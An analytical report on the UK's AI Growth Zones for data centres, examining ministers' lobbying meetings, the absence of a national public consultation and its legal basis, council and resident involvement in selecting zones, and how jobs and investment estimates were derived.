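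Part of the difference must come from the subject matter, since DSIT's officials were also responsible for science, which involves meeting universities. Spotlight's 95% figure also covers several departments and is a share of meetings, not appearances. Even so, the gap is more than 30 percentage points.

Trade unions made one of about 305 appearances, or 0.3%. That low figure is ordinary, since unions also made up 0.3% of those who met DSIT's ministers and senior officials before the election.

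The absence of environmental groups has at least one recent parallel. *Finance industry made up one-third of top Treasury meetings* (Ramsay, 2026) analysed 417 external meetings that senior Treasury officials held in 2026. None was with a trade union representative or an environmental expert, while 133 were with financial firms. But most Treasury business concerns the environment much less directly than a policy on data centres does, because data centres use large amounts of electricity and water.

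Ministers working on data centres mostly met businesses because ministers in economic departments mostly meet businesses. The 84% is therefore little evidence of a special effort to keep others out of this policy. That doesn't make the usual balance of meetings fair, and Havenhand and Hawley published their figures as a criticism of how the government makes economic policy.

The eleven-fold rise counted by Transparency International UK suggests that lobbying has increased, although the count does not separate out data centres. Some of the rise probably reflects the spread of AI into subjects such as health and schools, where organisations that had always met ministers began to mention it. But that probably does not explain all of such a large rise, which came while the government was inviting companies to invest in AI.

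### Does access lead to influence?

Havenhand and Hawley accept that a company with a lot of access does not always have direct influence over policy. But they argue that if most of the people a minister meets describe the same problem and want the same solution, the minister is likely to see the problem in their terms, even if no single company gets what it asks for. Other considerations then get less attention because hardly anyone at those meetings has a reason to raise them.

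Scottish records offer some evidence of what politicians hear from lobbyists. Transparency International UK sorted 103 AI-related lobbying meetings with Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament since 2022 by what the lobbyists argued for. In 63% of the meetings, lobbyists wanted more use of AI or more infrastructure for it, such as data centres. They discussed the risks in 9%, and the rest were neutral. Most of these politicians had no part in designing the AI Growth Zones, a UK government policy. But many of the same kinds of company lobby in London, so ministers there may well have heard a similar mix of arguments.

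It is much harder to show that these meetings changed the policy. That would require evidence of a measure that companies asked for in private and that the government would not otherwise have adopted. The November 2025 package includes measures that data centre companies want, such as faster grid connections, cheaper electricity in some areas and easier planning. Several companies had discussed data centres or the zones with Chandra in the year before. But a government that already wanted very large data centres would have tried to connect them to the grid, whoever it met. Slow connections were a well-known problem, and companies complained about them in public as well as in private.

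The timing of the meetings does not show who was heard either. The companies that Kanishka Narayan met in the last two days before the November paper probably came too late to change it, as the TUC did with the Action Plan. The meetings earlier in the autumn are more likely to have influenced the paper, but the returns do not show what the companies asked for.

If the UK had to publish full minutes of its meetings with lobbyists, anyone could compare what CoreWeave or Nscale asked for with what the November paper offered. The minutes that Spotlight obtained are too heavily redacted in places for that comparison. Since December 2024, about 1,500 managers at the European Commission have had to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists, including the main points raised and each side's position.

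The government's best reply is that it had to meet data centre companies because it wanted them to build data centres. It says the zones are meant to "unlock investment", and only companies can tell a minister what would persuade them to invest. Ministers need to know how much power a site requires and how long a developer will wait for it. Brickell wants much tighter lobbying rules, but also thinks governments should hear from businesses, alongside charities, unions and experts.

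Ministers have also denied that they listen only to technology companies. Maggie Jones, then a DSIT minister, told the House of Lords in a debate on AI and copyright that this charge was "as unfair as it is unfounded". Democracy for Sale's article *Revealed*, which reports the remark, counts 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft in Labour's first six months. Taken literally, the charge would be false for data centres, since about a fifth of the appearances at ministers' meetings on the subject were not by businesses.

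The need to attract builders explains the number of meetings with companies, but the government could have met other groups too. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero also depends on private companies for construction, and it met the French energy company EDF more than any other organisation. Yet Havenhand and Hawley found that civil society, consumer and public interest groups made up 3.3% of those who met its ministers and senior officials before the election, and 6.6% in Labour's first three months.

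At those rates, such groups would have appeared 10 to 20 times in ministers' meetings on data centres. Spotlight counted two appearances by community groups and none by environmental NGOs. Other charities could be among the roughly 40 appearances that Spotlight's published figures do not break down, and some of the groups at the energy department were probably there to discuss household bills, which are less directly related to data centre policy. But a few meetings with environmental groups over two years would have taken very little of ministers' time and would not have displaced any meetings with investors.

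## Was there no national public consultation, and did the law require one?

Spotlight on Corruption claims in *Zoned Out* that the government held "no national-level public consultation" on AI Growth Zones, or on AI data centres "more broadly". This is correct for the zones but too strong for data centres, because the government asked the public in 2024 how the planning system should treat them. UK law probably did not require a consultation on the zones, although campaigners could argue that an environmental treaty did.

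### Consultations since July 2024

In a public consultation, the government publishes a proposal, lets anyone reply by a set date, and considers the replies before it decides. Several exercises since the 2024 election resemble this, but only some meet the definition.

| Dates | Exercise | Who could reply | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 24 September 2024 | National Planning Policy Framework | Anyone | Planning in England, including data centres |
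| 10 to 28 February 2025 | Expressions of interest in the zones | Councils, regional authorities and companies | Possible sites |
| 16 December 2025 to 10 March 2026 | National Planning Policy Framework, further changes | Anyone | Planning in England, including data centres |
| Spring and summer 2026 | Inquiry by a committee of MPs | Anyone | Sustainability of data centres |
| 28 October 2026 to 8 January 2027 | Draft National Policy Statement | Anyone | Ministers' decisions on large data centres in England |

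The 2024 consultation is the main problem for Spotlight's wording. The law firm BCLP's *Proposed planning policy for data centres, gigafactories and biotech labs* (2024) lists data centres among the industries the government wanted the planning system to encourage. The housing ministry asked whether councils should plan for them. It also asked whether developers should be able to use the Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects (NSIP) regime, in which a minister decides, and whether only data centres above a certain size should qualify.

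The answers contributed to policy changes. According to *Powering the Future*, by the law firm CMS, the government revised the framework in December 2024 to require councils to consider the need for data centres. In October 2025, ministers announced that developers could ask to use the NSIP regime.

In Spotlight's defence, these were a few of more than 100 questions, and they grouped data centres with battery factories and laboratories. The ministry asked who should decide on data centres, a much smaller matter than how many the country should have and how much water and power they should use. Spotlight probably meant a consultation on those larger questions, because it contrasts the UK with countries that consulted on a national data centre strategy.

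The 2024 consultation also closed nearly four months before the government announced the zones, so nobody could have used it to comment on them. The next one, which opened in December 2025, was more likely to cover them, because DSIT had promised to consult on how much weight councils should give the zones. The law firm Browne Jacobson's guide to the changes, *Data centres and on site energy generation*, covers a related problem: a data centre and the power plant built to supply it can need consent from different authorities, which causes delays.

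Even a direct question about that weight would have come late, because the government had already named four of the five zones by then. It named the fifth, in Lanarkshire, while the consultation was open. The framework also applies only in England, which has two of the five zones.

Consultations on energy measures are more technical. DSIT promised one on how to calculate the electricity discount, and Ofgem normally consults before it changes the rules for grid connections. Anyone can reply, but replies usually come from energy companies and large electricity users.

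The February 2025 exercise invited bids, so residents who opposed the zones had no way to take part.

The MPs' inquiry is easy to mistake for a government consultation. Matikainen and Chanda (2026), who work at a research centre at the London School of Economics, addressed their evidence on the sustainability of data centres to the government in *Submission to the UK government consultation*. Energy UK, the trade association for energy companies, had used the same title for its evidence three months earlier, *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026), but called the exercise an "enquiry". Both were almost certainly writing to the Environmental Audit Committee, whose investigation Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit. This parliamentary committee can criticise ministers and make recommendations, but it doesn't make policy, so its inquiry does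 not count against Spotlight's claim.

No exercise in the table gave the public a say on whether to create AI Growth Zones, how to choose them or what they should receive. Spotlight could accurately have written that the government had never consulted on a national strategy for data centres in general.

### The draft National Policy Statement

On 28 October 2026, the day after *Zoned Out* came out, the government opened a consultation on how ministers should decide applications for large data centres. The report cannot have prompted it, because ministers had promised a policy statement on these decisions a year earlier, in a written parliamentary statement. DSIT said in November 2025 that it would consult within three months, so the consultation was more than eight months late. It was published with the 2026 Budget documents, which explains its timing better than the report does.

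Anyone can reply until 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). Replies go to the department's Data Centre Growth Policy Team, so the department took over at least this part of DSIT's work when Burnham abolished DSIT. The department particularly wants to hear from developers, infrastructure experts, planning authorities and communities where companies have built or may build data centres. It does not name environmental groups, but its invitation to "any other stakeholder groups" would include them.

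The statement will apply only to projects in the NSIP regime, which is optional for data centres. A developer first asks the secretary of state to accept the project as nationally significant. If the secretary of state agrees, the Planning Inspectorate examines the application and the secretary of state decides whether to approve it. The statement will guide all these steps. A developer can still apply to the council instead, even for a very large data centre.

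According to CMS, the regulations that opened this route to data centres set no minimum size and left that to later policy. The draft statement proposes a minimum of 100 MW, a fifth of the capacity the government expects an AI Growth Zone to support, so the statement could apply to many projects outside the zones.

Respondents can challenge the national need for data centres. The need is part of the draft, since the committee of MPs examining it has asked whether the government makes a "clear and evidence-based case" for it, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026). The department also accepts comments beyond its own questions, so someone who thinks the UK needs much less than the 6 GW the government expects by 2030 can send evidence for a lower figure. But ministers seem very unlikely to drop the need from this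 policy while they still require English councils to give it "substantial weight".

Respondents have less room to challenge particular sites. Developers choose where to build and then apply, so respondents can mostly try to influence the general tests that a site must pass. A stricter test on water shortages or the Green Belt could rule out some places without anyone naming them. Open Data Manchester, a non-profit that is helping people write responses, describes the consultation in its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) as about which projects should qualify and what local impacts developers must offer or manage.

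The zones are outside the consultation's stated scope, and the department does not mention them on the consultation page. A resident of Blyth could use the free-text comments to object to the North East zone, but the policy statement would not end it. People in Lanarkshire, Bridgend or Anglesey have even less to gain by replying, because the statement covers England and at most may be a relevant consideration in Scottish and Welsh decisions.

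The consultation lasts 72 days, which is fairly normal for a UK government consultation, though the period includes Christmas. The department did not publish its list of questions until 3 November, six days after the consultation opened. It says it may use AI to analyse and summarise the responses.

Technology companies had an earlier opportunity to give their views. In Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), a February letter to Liz Kendall, civil society groups wrote that the industry had "already engaged with the Government". They asked her to make sure that the policy statement dealt properly with energy use and environmental harm. The groups made their case eight months before the draft appeared, but they had to initiate the contact.

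The draft can also affect decisions before the consultation ends. According to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), the government told Parliament that ministers may treat a published draft as "an important and relevant matter" when they decide an application. An NSIP application usually takes more than a year, so few if any decisions will fall within these 72 days. But a developer preparing an application now would be sensible to follow the draft.

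### The petition for a UK-wide consultation

The wildlife campaign group Protect the Wild wanted a much broader consultation. Its founder, Robert Pownall, petitioned the government to consult on the environmental effects of AI data centres and on whether to restrict, pause or halt their expansion. The petition, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, opened on Parliament's website on 26 October 2026, the day before *Zoned Out* came out.

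The petition passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response within three days, and had 28,882 by 22 November. It needs 100,000 before Parliament will consider it for a debate, and it stays open until 26 April 2027.

The government refused to hold a national consultation on 23 November, according to *UK Government Rejects National Consultation on Environmental Impact of AI Data Centres* (Orwell, 2026). Ministers argued that the planning system should deal with environmental effects one application at a time, and pointed people to the consultation on the draft National Policy Statement. By 28 November the petition had more than 39,000 signatures.

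Orwell is presumably a pseudonym, and the small news site that carried the article would be a weak source on its own. But the business department gave the same reason in its reply to a different petition, Lidstone's *Ban the construction of new AI data centres*, which asked for an immediate ban that would include data centres with planning permission. The department said it wanted impacts "properly considered in individual planning decisions", and that planning authorities can refuse a data centre if its harm can't be adequately reduced.

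There is a reasonable case for this approach. The effects on a river or a street depend on the site, and a planning inspector with the developer's drawings can judge them better than a member of the public answering a general question. A national consultation would also take months, and the government sees slow construction as one of the main problems to solve.

Protect the Wild objects that case-by-case decisions make it harder to see the combined effect of many data centres. Clark and colleagues report that data centres' electricity use should rise four-fold by 2030, which would take it from 2.5% of the UK's current consumption to about a tenth. Yet a single 100 MW data centre, if it used power at the same rate as existing ones, would account for only about 0.1% of current consumption. An inspector could reasonably find that amount too small to matter, and inspectors could reach the same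 conclusion about each of the next 60 data centres.

When a large scheme needs an environmental impact assessment, the developer must assess its cumulative effects with nearby projects that already exist or have permission. This works fairly well for traffic, noise or a shared water source, but it is not designed to establish whether the country can supply all the data centres that companies want to build.

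The government has acknowledged that a large, concentrated build-out could put pressure on the supply of national resources. It did so in a ministerial statement from October 2026, which the department cites in its reply to Lidstone. The government proposed greater efficiency and flexibility as remedies, and encouraged operators to report their water and energy use each year.

Carbon emissions are the clearest gap. Orwell reports that under the draft policy the government would manage, across the whole economy, the emissions from running large data centres, instead of counting them against each project. The government's main policy statement for energy projects takes the same approach. If ministers leave emissions out of individual decisions because they are a national matter, they cannot also refuse a national consultation because individual decisions will deal with emissions. The consultation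 on the draft is the only place where the public can raise this, but it covers only projects in England that use the NSIP regime.

The public's role at the application stage has also become less secure, because Parliament has removed the legal duty on NSIP developers to consult local people before they apply. Residents can still send their views to the Planning Inspectorate after a developer applies. During the Lords debate on the data centre rules, one member asked the government to guarantee that communities would still have "real and effective opportunities" to be heard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025).

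### When the law requires a consultation

UK ministers have no general duty to consult the public before they make a policy. The High Court set out the exceptions in a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III. A duty can arise if a statute imposes one, if the government has promised to consult or has an established practice of consulting, or, in exceptional cases, if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

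Ministers created AI Growth Zones through announcements. No Act of Parliament governs the zones or sets out how to choose one or whom to consult first. National Policy Statements, by contrast, have their own procedure in law.

A government promise to consult the public can be enough to create a legal duty to do so. In 2003 the government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace took it to court after a poor consultation in 2006 and won in 2007. DSIT promised consultations on planning rules and on the electricity discount, but it apparently never promised one on whether to have zones or where to put them.

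An argument from past practice would probably fail too. Freeports are the closest comparison, since the government also chose those areas through competitive bids and gave them special benefits. The Conservative government held a public consultation on freeports in 2020, several months before it invited bids. This shows that a government in a hurry can consult on this type of policy, but one example from a different government does not establish a practice.

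Conspicuous unfairness is hard to prove. Court cases have mostly involved people who stood to lose something they already had, such as a benefit or a place in a care home. The government could argue that designation itself takes nothing away from people living near a zone, because they can still object when a developer applies for planning permission.

If the government does consult, it must do so fairly, whether or not it had to consult in the first place. Courts apply four tests known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent:

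- the government must consult while it could still change its mind;
- it must explain the proposal well enough for people to give an informed reply;
- it must allow enough time for replies;
- it must consider the replies conscientiously before it decides.

These principles do not help anyone who wants to challenge the zones, because there was no consultation to test. Oddly, a government that might lose in court for consulting badly may be quite safe if it does not consult at all.

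The rules on fair consultation do apply to the draft National Policy Statement. The ten-week consultation period is probably long enough. The department is more open to legal challenge if it asks for evidence on need and then treats the question as settled. The High Court ruled against the government on a similar point in 2019, over a paragraph in the planning framework that supported fracking. Ministers had treated their policy as fixed and had not considered scientific evidence from campaigners, although an ordinary reader of the consultation would have thought the policy was open to discussion.

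### The Planning Act 2008

The Planning Act 2008 requires ministers to appraise the sustainability of a National Policy Statement, consult on the draft, publicise it and put it to Parliament before they adopt it. If the draft identifies particular places as suitable for development, ministers must also consult the councils there and publicise it locally.

The Act requires ministers to carry out whatever consultation they think appropriate. It sets no minimum length and does not list environmental groups to contact. The Gunning principles fill some of these gaps.

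The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Sharon Taylor, a planning minister in the Lords, confirmed that the data centre statement would need an appraisal of sustainability. Taylor also expected individual projects to go through environmental impact assessment, with bodies such as the Environment Agency able to comment.

None of these duties apply to the designation of an AI Growth Zone. The government announced the zones separately from any National Policy Statement. If it had named Culham or Blyth in one as a suitable place for large data centres, it would have had to consult local councils and publicise the plan in each area.

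### Strategic environmental assessment

Strategic environmental assessment means studying the environmental effects of a plan before adopting it, instead of waiting to assess individual projects. The rules for England date from 2004 and come from an EU directive that the UK kept after Brexit. Where they apply, the authority must publish an environmental report and let the public comment on both the report and the draft plan.

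This would be close to what Protect the Wild wants, because the authority has to consider cumulative effects. But the rules cover only plans required by legislation or an administrative rule. Courts have taken this to include plans that the law regulates but doesn't make compulsory. In most cases the plan must also set the framework for later decisions on planning permission.

A designation would probably not meet the first condition, because no law requires or regulates designations. Friends of the Earth lost on this point in 2019, when it argued that the government should have assessed the National Planning Policy Framework in this way. The High Court accepted that the framework guides planning decisions, but ruled that the rules did not apply because nothing required the government to produce the framework.

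The second condition is more evenly balanced. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not need a strategic assessment for its command paper on the HS2 railway, because Parliament could still reject the scheme. Councils can likewise reject a data centre in a zone. But DSIT designed its planning measures to favour the zones, which would make some outcomes more likely than others.

In October 2025 the government was considering a version of the policy that would have been easier to challenge. Data centres inside a zone would have received planning approval automatically unless a minister or metro mayor objected within a short period, according to CMS's *Powering AI Growth* (2025). Designating a zone would then have come close to granting planning permission. The package DSIT published about two weeks later kept the ordinary planning process.

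EuropeanPowell writes that the North East designation "added nothing to the ground", since nobody planned any data centres there beyond those that already had permission. This is quite effective as political criticism, but in court the government could use it to argue that the designation had no environmental effects to assess.

### The Aarhus Convention

The best legal argument for a consultation on the zones rests on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions that the UK ratified in 2005. Article 7 requires governments to let the public take part in preparing plans and programmes "relating to the environment". For policies, governments must only "endeavour" to provide opportunities to participate, to the extent appropriate.

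The treaty does not limit this to plans that domestic law requires, so the obstacle that Friends of the Earth faced in 2019 does not apply. The five zones, with their supporting measures on electricity, land and planning, could plausibly count as a programme. They also clearly relate to the environment, because the data centres will use so much electricity. The government could answer that the zones are an economic policy, that at most the weaker duty applies to them, and that the public can take part when developers apply for permission.

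UK courts do not directly enforce a treaty that Parliament has not written into domestic law. The judge in the Greenpeace case still cited the Convention and remarked that on environmental policy "consultation is no longer a privilege to be granted or withheld at will". That remark is the strongest support in English law for Spotlight's argument, but Greenpeace also relied on an explicit promise, and the remark has not become a general duty to consult.

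Campaigners can also complain to the Convention's compliance committee in Geneva. In 2013 it found that the UK had broken Article 7 by adopting a national renewable energy plan without public participation. A complaint about the zones could succeed for similar reasons. But the committee cannot cancel a designation, and its cases often take years, so some of the data centres might be running before it rules.

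### Has anyone gone to court?

The known legal action has been about individual data centres. Foxglove and the environmental charity Global Action Plan challenged the government's 2025 decision to approve one at Iver in Buckinghamshire, which is not in an AI Growth Zone. The government later conceded that the permission should not stand. Spotlight mentions no legal challenge to a zone's designation in its summary of *Zoned Out* and asks for changes in policy.

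It is now probably too late to challenge the existing zones. A claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and no later than three months after the decision. For Lanarkshire, the most recent zone, that period ended in April 2026, six months before Spotlight published its findings. Judges can allow a late claim but seldom do so without a good reason.

Each new decision will have its own deadline for a legal challenge. Opponents will have six weeks to challenge the National Policy Statement after ministers adopt it, and six weeks to challenge planning permission for a data centre. They would again have three months to challenge a sixth zone. Their case would be better than for the first five because they could show that ministers had already rejected the demand for a consultation, but they would still have to show that the government had broken a legal duty.

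## How were councils and residents involved in choosing the zones?

The government picked Culham before anyone could bid. For the later zones, developers needed written support from councils, which gave councils a formal role that residents did not have. Spotlight on Corruption found that councils and devolved governments in the chosen areas had very little contact with ministers or the most senior officials before designation.

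### The selection process

In February 2025 the UK government invited councils and companies to suggest sites. It asked councils for places that could host at least 500 MW, and was particularly interested in former industrial areas and in authorities "willing to work collaboratively on ambitious planning and energy solutions". It asked companies for a timetable to reach 500 MW and a list of the help they would need.

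Formal applications opened on 30 April. Councils, mayors, data centre developers and energy firms could all apply, by email. The UK government's criteria required each applicant to show:

- 500 MW of power by 2030, backed by a letter from the grid operator or a credible plan to generate electricity on site;
- written confirmation from the local water supplier that it could serve the site;
- at least 100 acres of land available for building by 2028;
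- planning permission, or a realistic plan to get it by 2028;
- letters of support from the relevant local authorities.

The last condition gave councils considerable power, since a council could probably have blocked a developer's bid by refusing to write a letter. But the criteria did not require councils to consult residents first. Applicants also had to show that they had engaged with "local stakeholders", and the government's two examples were development corporations and local enterprise partnerships. The partnerships were business-led bodies that the government had stopped funding in 2024. The government also asked applicants without planning permission how far any consultation on their plans had got, which was the nearest thing to a test of local opinion.

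The timetable made consultation even harder. Applicants who wanted a decision that summer had to apply by the end of May, a month after the process opened. Councils had known about the policy since January, so some could have started earlier, and the government also accepted later bids. But a council that waited for the criteria had no time to hold a proper public consultation before the first-round deadline.

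The planning condition also favoured places where a developer already had permission. Residents there had already had their chance to object to the buildings, but not to a zone.

### Contact with ministers and senior officials

Ten local authorities and devolved governments cover the five zones. According to EuropeanPowell's account of *Zoned Out*, five of them had no communication with DSIT's ministers, permanent secretary or directors general before designation, apart from any formal application. These were apparently the authorities for the North East, Bridgend, Anglesey, Gwynedd and North Lanarkshire. Two others exchanged a few emails with people at that level.

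The Welsh Government's Cabinet Secretary, a senior minister, had a 15-minute Teams call with a junior UK minister. Wales runs its own planning system, so the UK government needed Welsh ministers to deliver its planning promises there. DSIT addressed this in one sentence of its November 2025 policy paper, promising to work with devolved administrations on "reducing planning barriers".

In its summary, Spotlight on Corruption counts only one meeting between local authorities and ministers or the most senior officials before designation. This was probably a separate meeting with one of the two remaining bodies, because the Welsh Government is not a local authority.

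These findings draw on FOI requests as well as transparency returns, which would not show emails. Spotlight sent 40 requests to 18 government bodies over 12 months, according to Bot Mutiny. If the department searched properly, it should therefore have found a council leader's email to a minister.

However, Spotlight's count of contacts leaves out formal applications, which could run to dozens of pages on power, land and jobs, so a council could tell the government a great deal without meeting anybody. It also leaves out contact with officials below director general, who probably handled most of the correspondence on bids. Reading "no contact" as "no involvement" could therefore be misleading. Anglesey council, for example, belonged to the consortium that leads the North Wales zone, according to the UK government's announcement of the zone.

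Some councils may also have spoken to a minister when DSIT launched the formal process at techUK's London offices. Investors and local authorities could discuss their proposals there with Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, and Matt Clifford. If councillors from Bridgend or Blyth attended, Spotlight may have treated the event as part of the application process.

Companies still had more access to ministers than councils did. CoreWeave, a partner in the Lanarkshire zone, met DSIT ministers repeatedly in 2025, while North Lanarkshire Council had no contact with ministers before designation. CoreWeave had other British projects, so not all of those meetings would have concerned Lanarkshire. Councils could have dealt with junior officials by email, but so could companies, and many companies also met ministers.

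### Residents and developers' consultations

Ministers met both community groups too late to affect designation. They met the Chapelhall group on the day they announced the Lanarkshire zone. It was an obvious group to meet because DataVita, the zone's developer, has its data centres in the village, and ministers could have met it months earlier.

Spotlight found no independent consultation of residents in any of the chosen areas. EuropeanPowell reports that only the developers asked local people for their views. QTS, the data centre company building at Cambois, near Blyth (population about 40,000), sent 115,000 leaflets across the North East. Vantage, the developer of the Bridgend site, asked residents, "why do you think data centres are important to Wales?"

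Vantage's question is leading. Someone who thought the data centre would use too much electricity could say so only by rejecting the question's premise, and a company could quote the remaining replies as evidence of support. A company can also use a leaflet to tell people about a project without finding out what they think of it.

Planning law gives developers much of the job of early consultation, though the rules differ by nation:

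| Nation | What a developer must do before applying to the council for a large data centre |
|---|---|
| England | Nothing, in general, though national policy encourages early consultation |
| Wales | Publicise a draft application for at least 28 days, notify neighbours, and report on the responses |
| Scotland | Give the council at least 12 weeks' notice, hold at least two public events, and report on the responses |

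English law therefore did not require QTS to send any leaflets before it applied. In Wales, the developer must explain how it took account of the issues people raised, but it writes the consultation questions itself. The Gunning principles, which require a fair consultation, apply to public bodies, so a court would be unlikely to strike down a company's questionnaire for being one-sided.

Once a developer applies for planning permission, the council has to publicise the application and normally gives people at least 21 days to comment. The comments go to a public body instead of the company, and councillors or planning officers must consider them. All these rules concern a particular development, so they gave nobody a way to comment on whether the government should make the area an AI Growth Zone.

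The North East Combined Authority did consult people about its zone, but only after designation. On its *AI Growth Zone* page, it invites residents, businesses and community groups to email their views on a prospectus for the zone, including the opportunities they see and the risks the authority should plan for. A resident could use this to argue for better training courses or warn about water use, but the authority had already backed the zone, and the prospectus covers how to deliver it.

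### The North East's £30 billion

The North East zone is the best documented case. In September 2024 the government announced that a data centre development there would create over 4,000 jobs. Ten large data centres had planning permission by March 2025, and the area became a zone that September. Residents could object to the buildings before the council gave permission, but the area was not yet a zone and the government had not announced any of the zones' benefits.

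The figures were much larger when the zone was designated. In a press release of 16 September 2025, *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, the UK government said the zone was "set to" bring in £30 billion of investment and more than 5,000 jobs. Of the £30 billion, Blackstone, the American investment firm that owns QTS, had "already committed" £10 billion to the Blyth site. The other £20 billion was "potential" investment from future partners.

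Even the first part was less firm than the government suggested. In the same press release, James Seppala, who chairs Blackstone's European business, called the £10 billion "projected investment". DSIT calculated the second part from the site's electricity supply. That is a reasonable way to estimate how much investment a site could absorb, but it does not show that anyone wanted to invest the money.

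The North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* (2025) repeated the £30 billion total on the day of the announcement. North Tyneside Council's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched to accelerate jobs, skills* referred more carefully to "opportunities for an extra £20 billion from future partners". Residents could not have learned from any of these how DSIT had arrived at the £20 billion.

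By January 2026 ministers put the prospective investment in all five zones at £28.2 billion, according to *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, an analysis by the political monitoring firm Dods Political Intelligence. Lanarkshire accounted for £8.2 billion of that, which leaves £20 billion for the other four zones together. The total cannot include the full £30 billion for the North East, so ministers had apparently stopped counting most or all of the uncommitted money.

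### How one jobs estimate spread to three zones

Foxglove traced the earlier figure of 4,000 jobs to the developer, QTS. The Newcastle MP Chi Onwurah asked the government for the source of the figure, and the government named Northumberland County Council. Foxglove then sent the council a freedom of information request, and the council named QTS.

According to EuropeanPowell, DSIT has acknowledged that the later figure of 5,000 also came from the developer. QTS needed planning permission from the council when the first figure came out and had a clear interest in a high number.

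DSIT expected 1,600 of the 5,000 jobs to be direct, with 1,200 of those in construction. That leaves 400 permanent posts at Blyth, which is 8% of the total, or about 40 for each of the ten data centres. The North East Combined Authority told Spotlight that these posts would be for staff such as shift managers, electrical and mechanical workers, security guards and administrators. The government's press release had mentioned jobs in data engineering, AI research and AI safety. Some of those jobs could appear elsewhere in the region, but the data centres themselves would provide few.

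Two months after the North East announcement, DSIT promised "more than 5,000 new jobs for local communities" in South Wales. When asked for the source, DSIT (2025) said it had started from the 1,200 construction and 400 permanent jobs at Cambois. It scaled these up because South Wales would have "significantly higher capacity", then applied a multiplier of 1.5 to 1.6 to account for jobs at suppliers and elsewhere.

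A multiplier of 1.5 normally means that every two direct jobs support one more. On that basis the 1,600 jobs at Cambois become 2,400 to 2,560, so DSIT must have assumed that South Wales would need about twice as many workers. Roughly 800 of the 5,000 jobs would be permanent posts at the data centres and 2,400 would be in construction.

The doubling is hard to justify from what DSIT disclosed, because its reply gave no capacity for either place. DSIT expected South Wales to reach "hundreds of megawatts", while the government had announced 1.1 GW for the whole North East zone. The multiplier is easier to defend, because DSIT pointed out that it was well below the median in economic studies of data centres and close to one that the Scottish Government publishes for construction.

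DSIT also compared its result with other estimates, including one from a 2017 US Chamber of Commerce report that describes a much smaller data centre than those planned for a zone. DSIT's link to the report carries a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, which suggests that an official found the report with the chatbot, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

In a reply to the campaign group Action to Protect Rural Scotland, DSIT admitted that it had scaled down the North East jobs figure for Lanarkshire. EuropeanPowell reports that a Lanarkshire council later claimed 7,000 jobs, about twice DSIT's estimate. After the change of government, the Cabinet Office still used DSIT's figure in its August press release, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026), which promised "more than 3,400 jobs".

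| Zone | Jobs announced | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| North East | 5,000 | The developer's estimate |
| South Wales | 5,000 | Jobs at Cambois, scaled up |
| Lanarkshire | 3,400 | The North East figure, scaled down |
| North Wales | 3,450 | An estimate that the government commissioned from Oxford Economics |

These figures add up to 16,850 jobs, and about four-fifths of them depend on estimates for the North East. If QTS overestimated the jobs at Cambois, the government's figures for three zones are also too high. Few British data centres are large enough to compare, and it is normal to use one project to estimate another when there is little other evidence. But the government could have told people in Bridgend that the estimate of 5,000 jobs there was extrapolated from a data centre campus in Northumberland that QTS had not yet opened.

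In November 2025 the government announced nearly 6,500 jobs in North Wales, almost twice the independent estimate. It reached that total by adding the zone's jobs to 3,000 that a separate nuclear project would support at the peak of construction. In a parliamentary answer recorded by Lloyd (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, the government gave the zone's own figure and made clear that the Welsh totals include construction and temporary work.

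Some of the jobs promised "for local communities" may not be local. Dods Political Intelligence reports that when the government was asked to break down the projections, it said it had made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs would be or where. A job counted for Bridgend could therefore be at an equipment supplier in Birmingham.

### The dispute over permanent jobs

The industry's own national figures are higher than the Blyth example would suggest. In its foreword to Alpaca Communications' *Powering the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), a survey of public opinion on data centres, techUK estimates that British data centres already support over 43,000 jobs and contribute £4.7 billion a year to the economy. Clark and colleagues note that techUK derived the £4.7 billion from an average of international studies because official UK statistics do not treat data centres as a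 separate industry.

In a briefing published on 9 September 2026, the think tank Verdant estimated that planned data centres would create about a quarter of the permanent jobs that the industry projects (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). The government and techUK both rejected Verdant's method.

The figures DSIT used for South Wales give some support to Verdant. techUK estimated in 2024 that a typical British data centre of 5.7 to 7 MW employs between 20 and 88 people. DSIT inferred from this that a development of hundreds of megawatts would probably create thousands of jobs. But even at the lowest of those rates, a 500 MW site would need about 1,400 permanent staff, more than three times the 400 that Blyth's ten data centres are expected to employ. Large data centres evidently need far fewer people per megawatt than small ones, so scaling up from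 small sites will overstate the number of jobs.

This does not settle whether a quarter is the right proportion, or test the government's broader argument that data centres attract other employers. On the day Verdant's briefing came out, Burnham told the Commons that data centres "can be the magnet that clusters in other investment over time". If so, most of the benefit would come from firms that have not yet decided to move, and counting staff inside the data centres would miss it. The government would need evidence from places that already have large data centres to show that this happens.

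### Elected councils and planning committees

The best answer to Spotlight's criticism is that several councillors and mayors, who have to face voters, wanted a zone. Kim McGuinness, the mayor of the North East, spoke of "securing" the zone and promised that people across the region would benefit. Anglesey council helped lead its area's bid. North Lanarkshire Council welcomed a £300 million investment in its zone, according to Eichler's *North Lanarkshire Council welcomes £300m AI investment* (2026). If the government had consulted these bodies more, most would presumably have asked it to go ahead.

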